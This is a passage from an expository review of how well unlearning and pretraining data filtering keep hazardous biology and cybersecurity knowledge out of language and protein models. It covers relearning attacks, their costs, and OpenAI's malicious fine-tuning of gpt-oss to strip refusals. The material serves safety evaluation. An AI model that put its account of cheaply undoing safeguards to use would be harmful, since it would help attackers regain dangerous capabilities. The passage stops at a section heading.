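In *Distance Is Not Enough*, Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) continued the fine-tuning for longer. They used Llama 3.2 1B, a model with a billion weights, with TOFU's invented authors, and also included a retrained model. Their own method, Forget-Retain Pruning (FRP), sets to zero the weights that matter much more for the forget set than for the retain set. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) trains the model to treat the forgotten text as a rejected answer. The table gives *extraction strength*, which is near 1 if the model can reproduce an answer from its first few words and near 0 if it needs almost all of the answer as a prompt.

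| Passes over the text | Retrained model | FRP | NPO | RMU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.060 | 0.062 | 0.085 | 0.035 |
| 1 | 0.068 | 0.120 | 0.137 | 0.461 |
| 3 | 0.097 | 0.203 | 0.255 | 0.792 |
| 5 | 0.126 | 0.318 | 0.404 | 0.936 |
| 10 | 0.365 | 0.752 | 0.820 | 0.999 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that the knowledge eventually returns under every method, so the question is how fast. The text here included the forgotten answers, so some recovery was bound to happen, and the retrained model was learning them too. The useful comparison is therefore between each unlearned model's score and the retrained model's. By interpolation between the rows, FRP reached the retrained model's ten-pass score after about 5.5 passes, NPO after about 4.5, and RMU before the end of the first. FRP's head start was larger at lower scores. It needed just over one pass to reach the score that the retrained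 model reached after five.

FRP also made the model worse at other things. Its general usefulness score was 0.405, compared with 0.593 for the retrained model. The ten-pass test doesn't refute the results of Xiao and colleagues, both because it didn't include CIR or MCU and because they kept the tested facts out of the retraining text.

Another comparison in the same study is closer to the original test. When the researchers fine-tuned for one pass on the retain set alone, the retrained model stayed at about 0.06, while a version unlearned with RMU rose from 0.056 to 0.291. The retain set couldn't have supplied the knowledge behind that rise, because the retrained model didn't improve after training on the same text.

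### When a relearning test proves nothing

Any unlearning method can look permanent if the tester fine-tunes badly. Chen and colleagues varied only the learning rate. At the lowest rate, RMU's extraction strength after relearning was 0.047, hardly different from its starting point. It was 0.611 at a middle rate and 0.134 at the highest, where the fine-tuning had damaged the model. A tester who had tried only the lowest rate would have reported that RMU resists relearning.

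The choice of *optimizer*, the rule that turns errors into weight changes, mattered even more. Three of the five they tried either recovered nothing or wrecked the model, at the one learning rate used for that comparison. Chen and colleagues therefore discard any setting in which no method shows meaningful recovery. If a fine-tuning run can't restore even the knowledge that RMU removed, and RMU is a method known to be fragile, then its failure on a new method is no evidence that the new method works. Eight settings passed this check. Lee and colleagues address the same problem by running several learning rates and reporting the one that recovers most.

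A sound relearning attack can still give misleading results if the model is a poor test case. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) ran the same attack on eleven versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The version unlearned with RMU regained 27 percentage points. Versions that unlearning had barely changed regained almost nothing because they had lost almost nothing. Versions that had broken down altogether also regained little, because they could no longer do much. Chen and colleagues deliberately created a barely changed version by adding random noise to a model's weights. The noise removed hardly any knowledge, lowering the model's cybersecurity score only from 58.3% to 56.2%. After the attack the score was 53.5%, which could be mistaken for excellent resistance to relearning if the original score were overlooked.

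A convincing claim of resistance therefore needs a model that has lost the knowledge but still works, an attack that succeeds on a method known to be weak, and a retrained model put through the same attack. Even then, the result may not carry over to other data. In *UNO* (2025), a study of image generators, every unlearned model recovered less than the retrained model on handwritten digits but more on celebrity faces.

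### Who gains from slower recovery?

Unlearning can be useful even if it only hides knowledge. Deeb and Roger accept that safety doesn't strictly require removing knowledge, and that making it hard enough to reach could be sufficient. How hard it must be to reach depends on what users can do with the model.

Li and colleagues proposed unlearning mainly for closed models, whose users can send prompts but never get the weights. Those users can't themselves run the fine-tuning that defeats circuit breaking, and the best prompt attack in Che and colleagues' comparison raised the model's score by only two points. If the developer sells fine-tuning as a service, it can apply the unlearning again after each customer's run. It can also keep the original model for approved virologists and security professionals, who would otherwise lose a useful tool.

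Slower recovery also helps people who fine-tune an open-weight model for some ordinary purpose, because they can restore the hazardous knowledge by accident. When Chen and colleagues fine-tuned an RMU version of the open-weight model Zephyr 7B on retain-set text, its cybersecurity score rose from 27.0% to 42.4%, close to the original model's 44.6%. The FRP version's score rose only from 34.4% to 37.6%.

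A few extra passes over a small collection of text are little work for someone who has the weights and wants the knowledge. Only one person needs to succeed, because anyone can then download the restored copy. A developer planning an open-weight release should therefore assume that the model can regain at least its score from before the unlearning, unless a well-controlled relearning test shows otherwise. That score isn't an upper bound, because the same person can also train the model on papers the original never saw.

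## Does keeping text out of pretraining limit what a model can learn later?

Data filtering should avoid the main weakness of unlearning, which is that a little training can bring back what was removed. A model that was never trained on a text has nothing of it in its weights to bring back. Filtering is also easier to study, because researchers can train a second model on the unfiltered data and compare the two in later tests.

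In the experiments so far, filtered models start out knowing much less about the missing subject, and they usually need more training to catch up than unlearned models do. But the fine-tuning runs described below cost only roughly $100 or less in computing, and a filtered model can answer questions about the missing text without further training if the text is in its context.

### Leaving out one document in twelve

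O'Brien and colleagues wanted their *Deep Ignorance* models to lack the biology behind the WMDP questions. They used a language model to extract 6,178 technical terms from papers on the subject. Their strong filter discarded every document that contained at least two of those terms. It removed 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining and 9.36% in a shorter final stage that had more scientific text.

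Filtering with the list alone removed a lot of harmless text. On one mixed test set, the list caught 98% of the documents on the target subject, but 56% of the documents it flagged were about something else. The weak filter used the same list, but in the final stage a small classifier checked the flagged documents and kept those it classified as harmless. This reduced the share of data removed in that stage to 4.96%. Both filters took less than 1% as much computation as training.

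| Training data | WMDP-Bio Robust | Verified Cloze | MMLU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |

On the fill-in questions, both filtered models scored about as well as random guessing. They stayed above 25% on the multiple-choice version, but a model can get up to about a third of those questions right from the answer choices alone. Filtering barely reduced the models' general knowledge. Unfamiliarity with multiple choice doesn't explain the gap either, since extra practice raised the scores of the unfiltered model and the weakly filtered one by two points each.

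The unfiltered model is a rather weak comparison, though. Its fill-in score, corrected for guessing, suggests that it could answer only about 15% of the questions. Any later recovery therefore has to be detected within a gap of 8 to 12 points, on tests with a standard error of about 1.5 points.

Some large developers also filter their training data, as OpenAI did for biology content in its open-weight gpt-oss models. When O'Brien and colleagues wrote their paper, none of these developers had published exactly what they removed or how well their filters worked.

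### Ten thousand steps of fine-tuning

The researchers then fine-tuned the models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. Earlier defences for open-weight models had failed within several hundred steps. O'Brien and colleagues report that the filtered models improved but still performed well below the unfiltered model at the end. They also report that the filtered models resisted the fine-tuning more than ten times as long as models protected by circuit breaking.

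A control run used Wikipedia text instead of biology text. The filtered models' scores didn't change, while the circuit-broken models quickly regained theirs. General Wikipedia text teaches very little of this material, so the circuit-broken models must have already had most of it. The filtered models evidently didn't, which suggests most of what they gained in the biology run was new to them.

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of reversing the filter at under $100 and wrongly describes the biology run as recovering the lost performance. The *Deep Ignorance* models are reported to resist "up to" 10,000 training steps only because the test stopped there, and their scores were still below the unfiltered model's at that point. Training on 305 million tokens therefore produced a partial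 recovery, and nobody knows what a full one would cost.

The $50 price is about right for the run itself. O'Brien and colleagues report that their attacks took 17 hours on two H200 chips. Maiwald and colleagues take this to cover all four fine-tuning runs, or 8.5 chip-hours each, and round the cost up to $50. The pretraining speed supports their interpretation. Pretraining took 15,632 chip-hours for 550 billion tokens, so 305 million tokens at the same speed would take 8.7 chip-hours. At the same hourly price, pretraining one model would cost about $78,000.

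Filtering can therefore be far more durable than unlearning and still be cheap to attack. Che and colleagues undid leading unlearning methods in 16 steps. At this run's cost per step, 16 steps would cost about eight cents, 10,000 steps $50, and 200,000 steps about $1,000. O'Brien and colleagues accept that 10,000 steps isn't much in absolute terms, and that anyone able to run 100 could easily run thousands more.

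They expect good training text to be a bigger obstacle than computing power, and cite the cost of making WMDP. Much of the work on WMDP went into its questions, so its cost is a poor guide to the cost of a collection of papers. They add that nobody understands well how the effort spent on such a collection affects what a model learns from it.

The final scores are also only a lower bound on what a model could learn, and possibly a loose one, given how much training methods differed in the experiments on harmless text.

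### With the abstract in the prompt

Someone who already has the right paper may be able to put it in the prompt instead of training the model on it. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of 1,000 biology papers on the subject filtered out of pretraining. The questions were meant to be ones an expert could answer unaided and a non-expert would find hard without the abstract but trivial with it. When the prompt included the abstract, both the filtered models and the unfiltered one did well.

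Circuit breaking helped in the open-book test because it disrupts how a model processes any text on the subject. Models protected this way often failed even when the prompt contained the answer. Filtering and circuit breaking together withstood several other attacks better than either alone. But fine-tuning undoes circuit breaking, and no combination of defences the researchers tried withstood fine-tuning followed by the open-book test.

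Open-book quizzes like this one test only whether a model can find a stated answer. A model without background in a subject might well learn less from a difficult paper than a model with it, but the researchers didn't test that.

O'Brien and colleagues see the filtered model's ability to use text it is given as an advantage for closed models. A provider could connect the model to a database of the missing papers for users it trusts and withhold the database from everyone else.

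### Leaving out single words

An article about farming may mention food poisoning in one sentence. A filter that works on whole documents must either remove the whole article or keep the sentence. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead. They tried to remove medicine, a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject, while keeping the rest of biology.

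The classifier labels each token using the words on both sides of it, since "virus" can be a medical term or a computer security term. *Loss masking* leaves the medical tokens in the model's input but doesn't train the model to predict them. *Removal* also replaces them with a blank marker, so the model never sees them.

Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. After token filtering, the largest scored about as well as guessing on two sets of medical exam questions. Its scores in other sciences and the humanities did not fall much, apart from a slight drop in biology. When asked about common health problems, filtered models often produced nonsense, such as "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria". For the same loss of medical ability, filtering tokens reduced ability in biology less than filtering documents did.

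### What a 7,000-fold slowdown means

Rathi and Radford express the effect of filtering as a *compute slowdown*. Suppose a filtered model, trained with an amount of computation C, predicts medical papers with a certain accuracy. Let C₀ be the computation that an unfiltered model would need to predict them equally well. Then

slowdown = C / C₀.

At 1.8 billion weights, the slowdown was more than 7,000 for token removal and about 30 for document filtering.

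The 7,000-fold figure seems to be an extrapolation. Larger models in this study trained on proportionally more text, which works out to about 890 times as much computation for the largest model as for the smallest. A model 7,000 times behind predicts medical papers worse than even the smallest unfiltered model, so estimating its equivalent computation requires extending the trend line beyond the measured range. Token removal clearly had a much bigger effect than document filtering, but the exact figure is uncertain.

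A slowdown also measures how little the filtered model has learned, which is different from how hard it is to teach. Rathi and Radford measured that difficulty separately by fine-tuning each model on medical papers until it predicted them as well as the unfiltered model did, using whichever learning rate got there fastest. For comparison, they did the same with unfiltered models to which they had applied RMU, an unlearning method.

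| Defence, at 1.8 billion weights | Compute slowdown | Fine-tuning tokens needed, relative to RMU |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RMU | – | 1 |
| Document filtering | about 30 | 1.5 |
| Token loss masking | – | 3 |
| Token removal | over 7,000 | 13 |

Token removal set the model back more than 200 times as far as document filtering did, yet catching up took only about 9 times as many tokens as it did after document filtering. This is probably because a filtered model has already learned English, chemistry and most of biology, so fine-tuning only has to add medicine, using text that contains little else.

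Document filtering does surprisingly badly in this table. Filtered models needed only 1.5 times as many tokens as RMU models to recover, whereas the filtered *Deep Ignorance* models resisted retraining more than ten times as long as models protected by circuit breaking. The two studies cover different subjects and defences, but they also measure recovery differently. Rathi and Radford counted the tokens needed to fully match the unfiltered model. The RMU models recovered much of their ability almost immediately and the rest slowly, while the filtered models improved gradually. O'Brien and colleagues tracked scores during a run in which the filtered models never fully caught up, which makes the difference in early recovery more visible.

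*DETER* (2026), which also used medical text, supports this explanation. It too measured how much fine-tuning a model needed to match an unfiltered one, and the amount was similar for RMU and filtering at every model size. The early part of recovery probably matters more for judging misuse, since a model can become useful well before it fully matches the unfiltered one.

### What gets past a filter

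No filter catches everything, and models can learn from the little that gets through. Rathi and Radford recall that OpenAI's GPT-2 learned basic French from English documents that occasionally contained a few French words.

Rathi and Radford tested how much classification errors matter by flipping some of their classifier's decisions at random. Even a small increase in the error rate made filtering considerably less effective. A less accurate classifier can still work if it removes text more aggressively, but the model then learns less about other subjects. Filtering had more effect on larger models, but Rathi and Radford warn that this trend could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous subject from the few examples the filter misses.

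Filtering also works better for some kinds of content than for others. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another group had trained after filtering out toxic text, and found that they didn't consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered models. They suggest that filtering works for precise facts found in only a small part of the training data. A model needs no such facts to be rude, so it can learn rudeness from almost any text.

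### Restoring protein models for $80

Similar experiments exist for models that read biological sequences instead of ordinary language. A *protein language model* treats a protein as a string of letters, one for each amino acid, and learns by filling in hidden letters. Developers usually release these models with open weights, and some leave viral sequences out of the training data as a precaution.

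Maiwald and colleagues trained protein models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion weights, with and without viral proteins in the training data. Each model was trained on about 315 billion tokens. The broadest filter removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, which made up 4.77% of the sequences.

The filtered models were worse than the unfiltered ones at filling in viral proteins and about as good on others. In another test, the models ranked mutations by their effect on a protein, and the researchers compared the rankings with laboratory measurements using *rank correlation*, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. The correlation for viral proteins rose by 0.196 from the smallest model to the largest without filtering, but by only 0.071 when viral proteins were missing from training. On other proteins, it rose by about 0.23 for both sets of models. Filtering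 reduced the larger models' performance on viral proteins more because they would have learned more from the missing data.

The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on viral proteins until they matched unfiltered models of the same size. An exaFLOP is 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations. The table gives ranges because the researchers tested the models only at intervals. Its last two columns are calculated from the published figures.

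| Model size (weights) | Computation to recover filling in letters | Cost at $4 per chip-hour | Tokens, as a share of pretraining |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 and 35 million | under 0.04 exaFLOPs | under $0.15 | at most 0.04% |
| 150 million | 0.29–0.44 exaFLOPs | $1–1.50 | 0.08–0.12% |
| 650 million | 4.1–4.6 exaFLOPs | $14–15 | 0.29–0.33% |
| 3 billion | 14–24 exaFLOPs | $47–79 | 0.25–0.42% |

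These figures are for viruses that infect bacteria and for unclassified viruses, and performance on some other groups recovered sooner. Restoring the ability to predict the effects of mutations cost less, about $16 to $23 for the largest model. As a side effect, the model with 650 million weights got slightly worse at non-viral proteins, but this loss was much smaller than its gain on viral ones.

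The recovered model also performed like the unfiltered one after further training. When the researchers trained both on laboratory measurements of mutations, their correlations on new viral proteins were within 0.001 of each other, while the correlation for a filtered model without the recovery step was 0.063 lower. This is good evidence that fine-tuning had restored the underlying ability as well as the test score.

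Training the filtered model only on measurements of non-viral proteins closed 63% of the gap between its score on viral proteins and the unfiltered model's original score. The same training also improved the unfiltered model, which kept a lead of 0.091. So the filtered model was already capable of more on viral proteins than its first score showed, but it still needed the missing data to catch up.

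Maiwald and colleagues trained only one model for each combination of size and data, so small differences between sizes could be due to chance. Their cost estimates exclude the work of finding and preparing the sequences. They consider this exclusion reasonable for proteins, because most of the relevant data is public, but not necessarily for other kinds of model.

### Genome models trained without viruses

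Evo 2 is an open-weight model of DNA and other genetic sequences. Its developers excluded from the training data any viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants. In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) tested how well this precaution worked in the 7-billion-parameter version.

Before fine-tuning, Evo 2's rank correlation for mutations in human viruses was 0.034, close to zero. It rose to 0.164 after fine-tuning that took 28.9 chip-hours, which would cost about $116 at the hourly price in the table. The new score was close to that of ESM 2, a protein model whose developers hadn't filtered out these viruses. But ESM 2 is a different kind of model, and no unfiltered Evo 2 exists, so the result doesn't show what share of the ability lost to filtering was restored. A correlation of 0.16 is also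 weak, and Wei and colleagues say the model's abilities are still too limited to exploit readily.

A model can recover more of what was filtered out when the new text is closely related to it. After less than one chip-hour of training on related species, Evo 2 could predict the sequences of a species it had never seen about as well as it predicted harmless DNA from its original training data. Training transferred much less between more distant groups. In one case the model improved by about 20% but still fell short of its performance on harmless DNA, and in another it didn't improve significantly. A filter that removes one species and keeps its close relatives therefore offers little protection. Filtering whole families works better, and Maiwald and colleagues likewise found that most of the damage stayed within the families they had removed.

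Wei and colleagues also looked for relevant knowledge inside Evo 2 before any fine-tuning. They used several thousand labelled examples to fit a *linear probe*, a simple formula that predicts a mutation's effect from the numbers in one of the model's layers. The probe's predictions reached a correlation of 0.159, about the same as fine-tuning had achieved. The researchers conclude that the filtered model already contained useful information about viruses.

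The control makes this result less striking. The same kind of probe on Llama 3.1 8B, a language model with no training on genetic sequences, had a calculated score of about 0.10, so much of Evo 2's score may have come from the labelled examples. Still, an evaluator who had looked only at Evo 2's ordinary output would have set the lower bound far too low.

*ViroBench* (Ye, Hu and colleagues, 2026) offers some indirect evidence that training data matters. It tested 66 genome models on viral sequences and found that training on a wide variety of species helped more than having more weights. The models differ in many other ways, but when the researchers retrained a small one on more varied data, it did 67.5% better than the original.

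### Does recovery get harder as models grow?

Rathi and Radford found that larger filtered models needed a smaller share of their pretraining computation to catch up, whereas Maiwald and colleagues found that larger models needed a larger share. Maiwald and colleagues note the contradiction. Most of the difference probably arises because the two studies divide by different quantities.

Maiwald and colleagues trained every model on the same number of tokens. Rathi and Radford trained larger models on more, from about 1.2 billion tokens for the smallest to 36 billion for the largest. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a small model needs 0.1 billion tokens to catch up and a large one needs 1 billion. If both are pretrained on 315 billion tokens, the tokens needed to catch up rise from 0.03% of pretraining for the small model to 0.3% for the large one. If the small model is instead pretrained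 on 1.2 billion tokens and the large one on 36 billion, that share falls from 8% to 3%, even though the large model still needs ten times as many tokens to catch up.

The rise that Maiwald and colleagues report is also clear only up to 650 million weights. Measured in tokens, the ranges for the two largest models overlap, so the 3-billion-weight model may have needed a smaller share than the next largest.

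For a developer deciding whether to release a model, the absolute cost matters more than the share. That cost clearly rose in the protein models, from a few cents to tens of dollars. Between the two largest, it rose three- to sixfold, while the number of weights rose about 4.6-fold. If the cost stayed proportional to size, a model with 300 billion weights would cost $5,000 to $8,000 to restore. This estimate extrapolates a long way from two models, and the sum would still be small for an organisation. Maiwald and colleagues think the cost could become a substantial obstacle for much larger models.

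### Making a model slower to teach

Besides filtering out text, O'Brien and colleagues had Claude rewrite papers on the filtered subject so that they were wrong, and mixed them into the final stage of pretraining. They hoped that a model with false beliefs would be harder to teach than an ignorant one. It seemed to learn slightly more slowly under attack, but they found no convincing improvement over filtering alone. Training on the false papers often raised the filtered models' test scores. They suspect this training made the models more familiar with biological language, which helped them exploit shortcuts in the tests.

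*DETER* reports better results from suppressing a subject during pretraining. On medical text, its models needed more fine-tuning to catch up than models with filtered documents or filtered tokens. At the largest size, the *DETER* models needed nearly 14 times as much as models unlearned with RMU. The computation needed to undo the suppression grew more than fivefold from the smallest model to the largest.

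It may seem odd that any model could be harder to teach than one that has never seen the subject. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) gives a theoretical reason why this is possible. Write D for the harmful text that the filter removed and θ for the model's weights after training. If the filter is perfect and nothing else in training depends on D, then

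I(D; θ) = 0,

where I is mutual information. This is the strict standard that Deeb and Roger set for unlearning. But the equation doesn't determine how the weights will respond to further training. The permitted text may have taught the model concepts that make the missing subject easy to learn.

The paper also describes a one-time adjustment to some of a model's weights that makes it slower to fine-tune than another model, without changing its outputs or requiring further filtering. The result holds only for the fine-tuning runs and budget in that experiment, and an attacker who trains all the weights might avoid the slowdown. Still, two models that know equally little about a subject can differ in how much training they need to learn it. A developer therefore can't work out from what the filter removed how much training a model would need to learn that material. The developer has to measure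 this by fine-tuning the model, and somebody else may find a method that needs less.

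## What did OpenAI find when it fine-tuned its own open-weight model for the worst case?

Before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI fine-tuned the larger one to be as capable as possible at dangerous tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Its biology scores rose, mostly because it stopped refusing requests and could search the web, while its cybersecurity scores barely changed. On most tests it still did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged below its threshold for high risk. But OpenAI didn't train the model on the documents it had filtered out of pretraining, so nobody knows how much the model could learn from them.

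### An earlier test with Llama 2

A small test did include training on papers about a dangerous subject. In *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*, Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023) started from a version of Meta's Llama 2 70B that other developers had trained, for about $200, to stop refusing requests. They then used LoRA to train it further, for about $20, on public virology papers. Seventeen participants spent one to three hours questioning this model and Meta's ordinary version. They played terrorists trying to obtain an influenza virus from a past pandemic, and they could also search the web.

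None of the participants got all the information they needed, though one came close. All but one found the modified model much more helpful than the ordinary one. However, the ordinary model refused almost every openly malicious request, so this comparison mainly shows the effect of refusals. The test had no group using only the web, so it couldn't show how much either model added to an ordinary search.

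The virology training didn't noticeably improve the model. That is only weak evidence that the model couldn't learn anything from the papers, because Gopal and colleagues describe just one cheap run and give no test scores from before and after. The experiments on harmless text showed that training on a small set of documents can fail even when the same model learns a lot from a rewritten version of them.

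### The attacker OpenAI had in mind

In OpenAI's study, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed a technically skilled attacker who had good reinforcement learning software and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, and who could collect training data on harmful subjects. This attacker couldn't build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch but could train an existing one much further.

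OpenAI simulated an attacker by using its own reinforcement learning system to train a nearly finished version of gpt-oss-120b, a procedure it calls *malicious fine-tuning*. The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, and with a little tuning the model kept its scores on general benchmarks. They then trained it separately for biology and cybersecurity.

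The paper presents this fine-tuning as a way to find the upper limit of misuse, but it gives only a lower bound on that limit. The budget is also vague, because the paper states how much it assumes an attacker could spend but not how much OpenAI's own runs cost.

### Biology

During the biology training, the model could search the web while it worked on a problem. The training tasks included public test sets, such as the biology and chemistry parts of WMDP, and some of OpenAI's own collections. Early experiments had shown that the model was furthest behind human experts at correcting laboratory protocols, so the researchers made extra training data by having o3 put errors into protocols from the internet, and trained gpt-oss to find them.

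The main evaluation used four tests. The last column compares the fine-tuned model with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

| Test | What it asks for | Expert score | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against open-weight rivals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tacit Knowledge | Practical knowledge that is hard to find in print | 80% | About level with Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Errors in laboratory protocols | 54% | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
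| Gryphon Free Response | Long answers about biological threats | About 20% | No clear difference from any of the three |
| TroubleshootingBench | Causes of failure in unpublished protocols | – | Clearly better than all three |

The fine-tuned model beat o3 by one point on Tacit Knowledge but did worse on the other three tests. It also remained worse than experts at debugging protocols, despite the extra training data. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, helped run four more tests. On average, the model did about as well as o3 on these, and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing.

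TroubleshootingBench is probably the most informative of the four main tests, because a model can't look up the answers. Experts with doctorates wrote down protocols they had used in the lab that weren't available online. For each question, they imagined a mistake in one of the steps, described how the experiment would turn out, and asked for the cause. OpenAI kept 52 protocols, with three questions on each. gpt-oss beat its open-weight rivals on this test even before the malicious fine-tuning.

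On Gryphon Free Response, the released model scored about zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned model exceeded the expert score. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to ending the refusals and to web browsing. In the terms used here, ending refusals is elicitation, and browsing turns a closed-book test into an open-book one. The study is therefore weaker evidence of how much biology the model could learn than one might expect from the long list of training data.

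The researchers tried spending more computation on each question by asking the model several times and taking its most common answer. This also didn't improve its scores on the two tests where they tried it.

### Cybersecurity

For cybersecurity, the researchers trained the model on 264 *capture-the-flag* challenges from high-school and college competitions and an uncategorised set. In these exercises, the player breaks into a program or system to find a hidden piece of text. The model could use a command line with security tools and search the web. Because many solutions have been published, the researchers blocked every site they could find that had one, and they saw no cheating. They kept the professional-level challenges for the final test.

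The model's score on the professional challenges rose slightly, but chance could explain the increase. The researchers also trained gpt-oss on successful solutions from a forerunner of o3, and in another experiment let it choose the best of several possible next steps. Neither method raised its score by more than four percentage points, and o3 did at least as well as every version of gpt-oss on every test.

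The harder exercises were five simulated computer networks, in which a model has to chain several steps together. Four were rated easy and one medium. Every model, including o3, scored 0% without hints.

Fine-tuning probably did so little because removing refusals and adding web search, which had helped most in biology, were of little use here. The original model never refused these tasks. After training, the model didn't try to search in 74% of cases, and a search turned up something useful in only 4%. Most of its failures came from wasting time on slow commands, using tools incorrectly, and giving up on promising approaches too soon, problems that have little to do with security knowledge.

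That explanation is plausible, but it doesn't show that the score is the highest the model could reach. The training set was small and included no previously unknown flaws in real software. Wallace and colleagues also used simple supporting software, and they cite earlier work in which systems that divide a task among several agents did better. Better supporting software can greatly raise a model's score, as the GPT-4 Turbo example showed, so the score could have been much higher with a better setup.

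### What 367 attempts would mean

An attacker can also simply try again. *Pass@k* is the percentage of challenges that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Wallace and colleagues fitted this formula to the scores on the professional challenges:

pass@k = 100 · (1 − (1 − p)^(k^α))

Here p is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, and α accounts for attempts that fail in similar ways. If α is 1, the attempts are independent. For example, if p were 0.1, ten independent attempts would give a pass rate of 65%. If α were 0.5, the pass rate would be only 28%, because later attempts would mostly repeat earlier mistakes.

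From the fitted curve, the researchers estimate that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to reach 75%, an estimate they call naive. The formula always approaches 100%, so it assumes the model would eventually solve every challenge. If more than a quarter of the challenges were beyond the model, it would never reach 75%. The paper's confidence intervals are for 12 attempts, so 367 is probably a long extrapolation.

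Whether 367 attempts is a lot depends on the target. An attacker who searches open-source code for flaws can make hundreds of attempts on a private machine. Even at a hypothetical $10 each, 367 attempts would cost $3,670, a tiny part of the assumed budget. An attacker trying to break into a live system unnoticed can't fail hundreds of times. So the same model can be much more useful for the first kind of attack than for the second.

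### The documents OpenAI left out

OpenAI filtered documents with hazardous content, especially about biosecurity, out of gpt-oss's pretraining data and roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets. The malicious fine-tuning did not reverse either change. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that further pretraining on the filtered documents might make the model more capable, since many harmful abilities depend on combining knowledge as well as reasoning.

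They do offer some evidence that the halving had little effect. OpenAI's closed model o4-mini did about as well as gpt-oss on general benchmarks, but its biology data hadn't been halved. If the missing half mattered, o4-mini should have been better at biology. The researchers trained o4-mini to stop refusing, using the same data as for gpt-oss, and the two models' biology scores were similar. They suggest that an attacker may not get large, quick gains from giving gpt-oss more biology text.

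This argument is reasonable for the halved datasets but doesn't extend to the filtered documents. A model that trains on half the text about a subject can still learn most of the common facts because they appear many times. But a fact that appears only in the filtered documents is missing from the training data. The paper doesn't say whether o4-mini had trained on those documents. If it hadn't, comparing the two models can't show what either would have learned from them.

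The evidence isn't strong even for the halving. In the EntiGraph experiments, doubling the training text usually added only one or two points. If biology pretraining works similarly, the effect of halving the data could easily be too small to detect on tests whose confidence intervals are several points wide. o4-mini is also an imperfect comparison because it may differ from gpt-oss in many ways besides its biology data, and some other advantage of gpt-oss could have made up for the missing text.

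Web browsing reduces the problem somewhat, since the fine-tuned model could look up filtered documents that are still online. But looking up a paper during a task is different from having learned a whole literature, and the study measured only the effect of looking things up. The experiments with filtered models showed that training on missing text can restore part of what a filter removed, and an attacker with a million dollars could afford to try it. OpenAI could test this by training gpt-oss on the documents it filtered out, with rewriting and replay, before repeating the malicious fine-tuning.

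### Why untrained rivals make the comparison uncertain

OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss but not the rival open-weight models. Wallace and colleagues point out that their results therefore underestimate what the rivals could do in the worst case. This may overstate how dangerous gpt-oss is relative to them, so their conclusion that it adds little might seem safe.

However, the score for gpt-oss is also only a lower bound, and subtracting one lower bound from another doesn't give a bound on the difference. Suppose the fine-tuned gpt-oss scores 45 and the best rival, as released, scores 40, a measured difference of 5 points (all numbers here are invented). If fine-tuning could raise the rival to 50, gpt-oss would add nothing. But if gpt-oss could reach 60 after training on the filtered documents, and the rival could reach only 42, gpt-oss would add 18 points.

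The researchers expect most of the differences in set-up to favour gpt-oss, and they are probably right for the methods they tried, because they gave gpt-oss extra training and tools that the rivals mostly lacked. But this reasoning doesn't cover methods they didn't try on any model, such as restoring filtered text, which might help gpt-oss more than a rival whose developer had filtered less.

OpenAI also compared the released models, running gpt-oss without web browsing. On most of the biology tests, at least one existing open-weight model scored about as well as gpt-oss. This supports OpenAI's view that the release made little immediate difference to someone who would use the model without modifying it.

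### Added risk and absolute risk

*Added risk*, which Wallace and colleagues call marginal risk, is the harm a new model makes possible beyond what people could already do with existing models. *Absolute risk* is the harm people could do with the model, whatever else is available. If a dangerous model is already public, releasing an equally dangerous one may add little risk, but the new model's absolute risk is still high.

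The study assesses added risk by comparing gpt-oss with other open-weight models, and absolute risk mainly by comparing it with o3, which OpenAI had placed below its "High" level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it can meaningfully help novices create a known biological threat. If o3 is below that level and fine-tuned gpt-oss is generally weaker than o3, then gpt-oss should be below it too. This inference assumes that the benchmarks reflect real danger, but most of them are harmless substitutes for dangerous tasks. The margin below "High" in biology may also have been small, since OpenAI was already treating a newer product, ChatGPT Agent, as "High" in that field.

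Developers can't rely on added risk alone. Suppose each new open-weight model scores 3 points higher than the last on a dangerous task. Every developer could truthfully claim to have added little, but after ten releases the best available score would be 30 points higher. Wallace and colleagues warn that small steps like these could add up to a very dangerous model, so they say developers should also consider absolute risk.

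Comparing an open model with the best closed one has a similar problem, because the closed models keep improving. In 2025, OpenAI judged o3 to be well below "High" in cybersecurity. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that its Astra model had reached "Critical". A suitably equipped model at that level can find new flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to attack them without step-by-step human direction. An open-weight model could therefore remain behind Astra and still be very dangerous.

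### What developers reported in 2026

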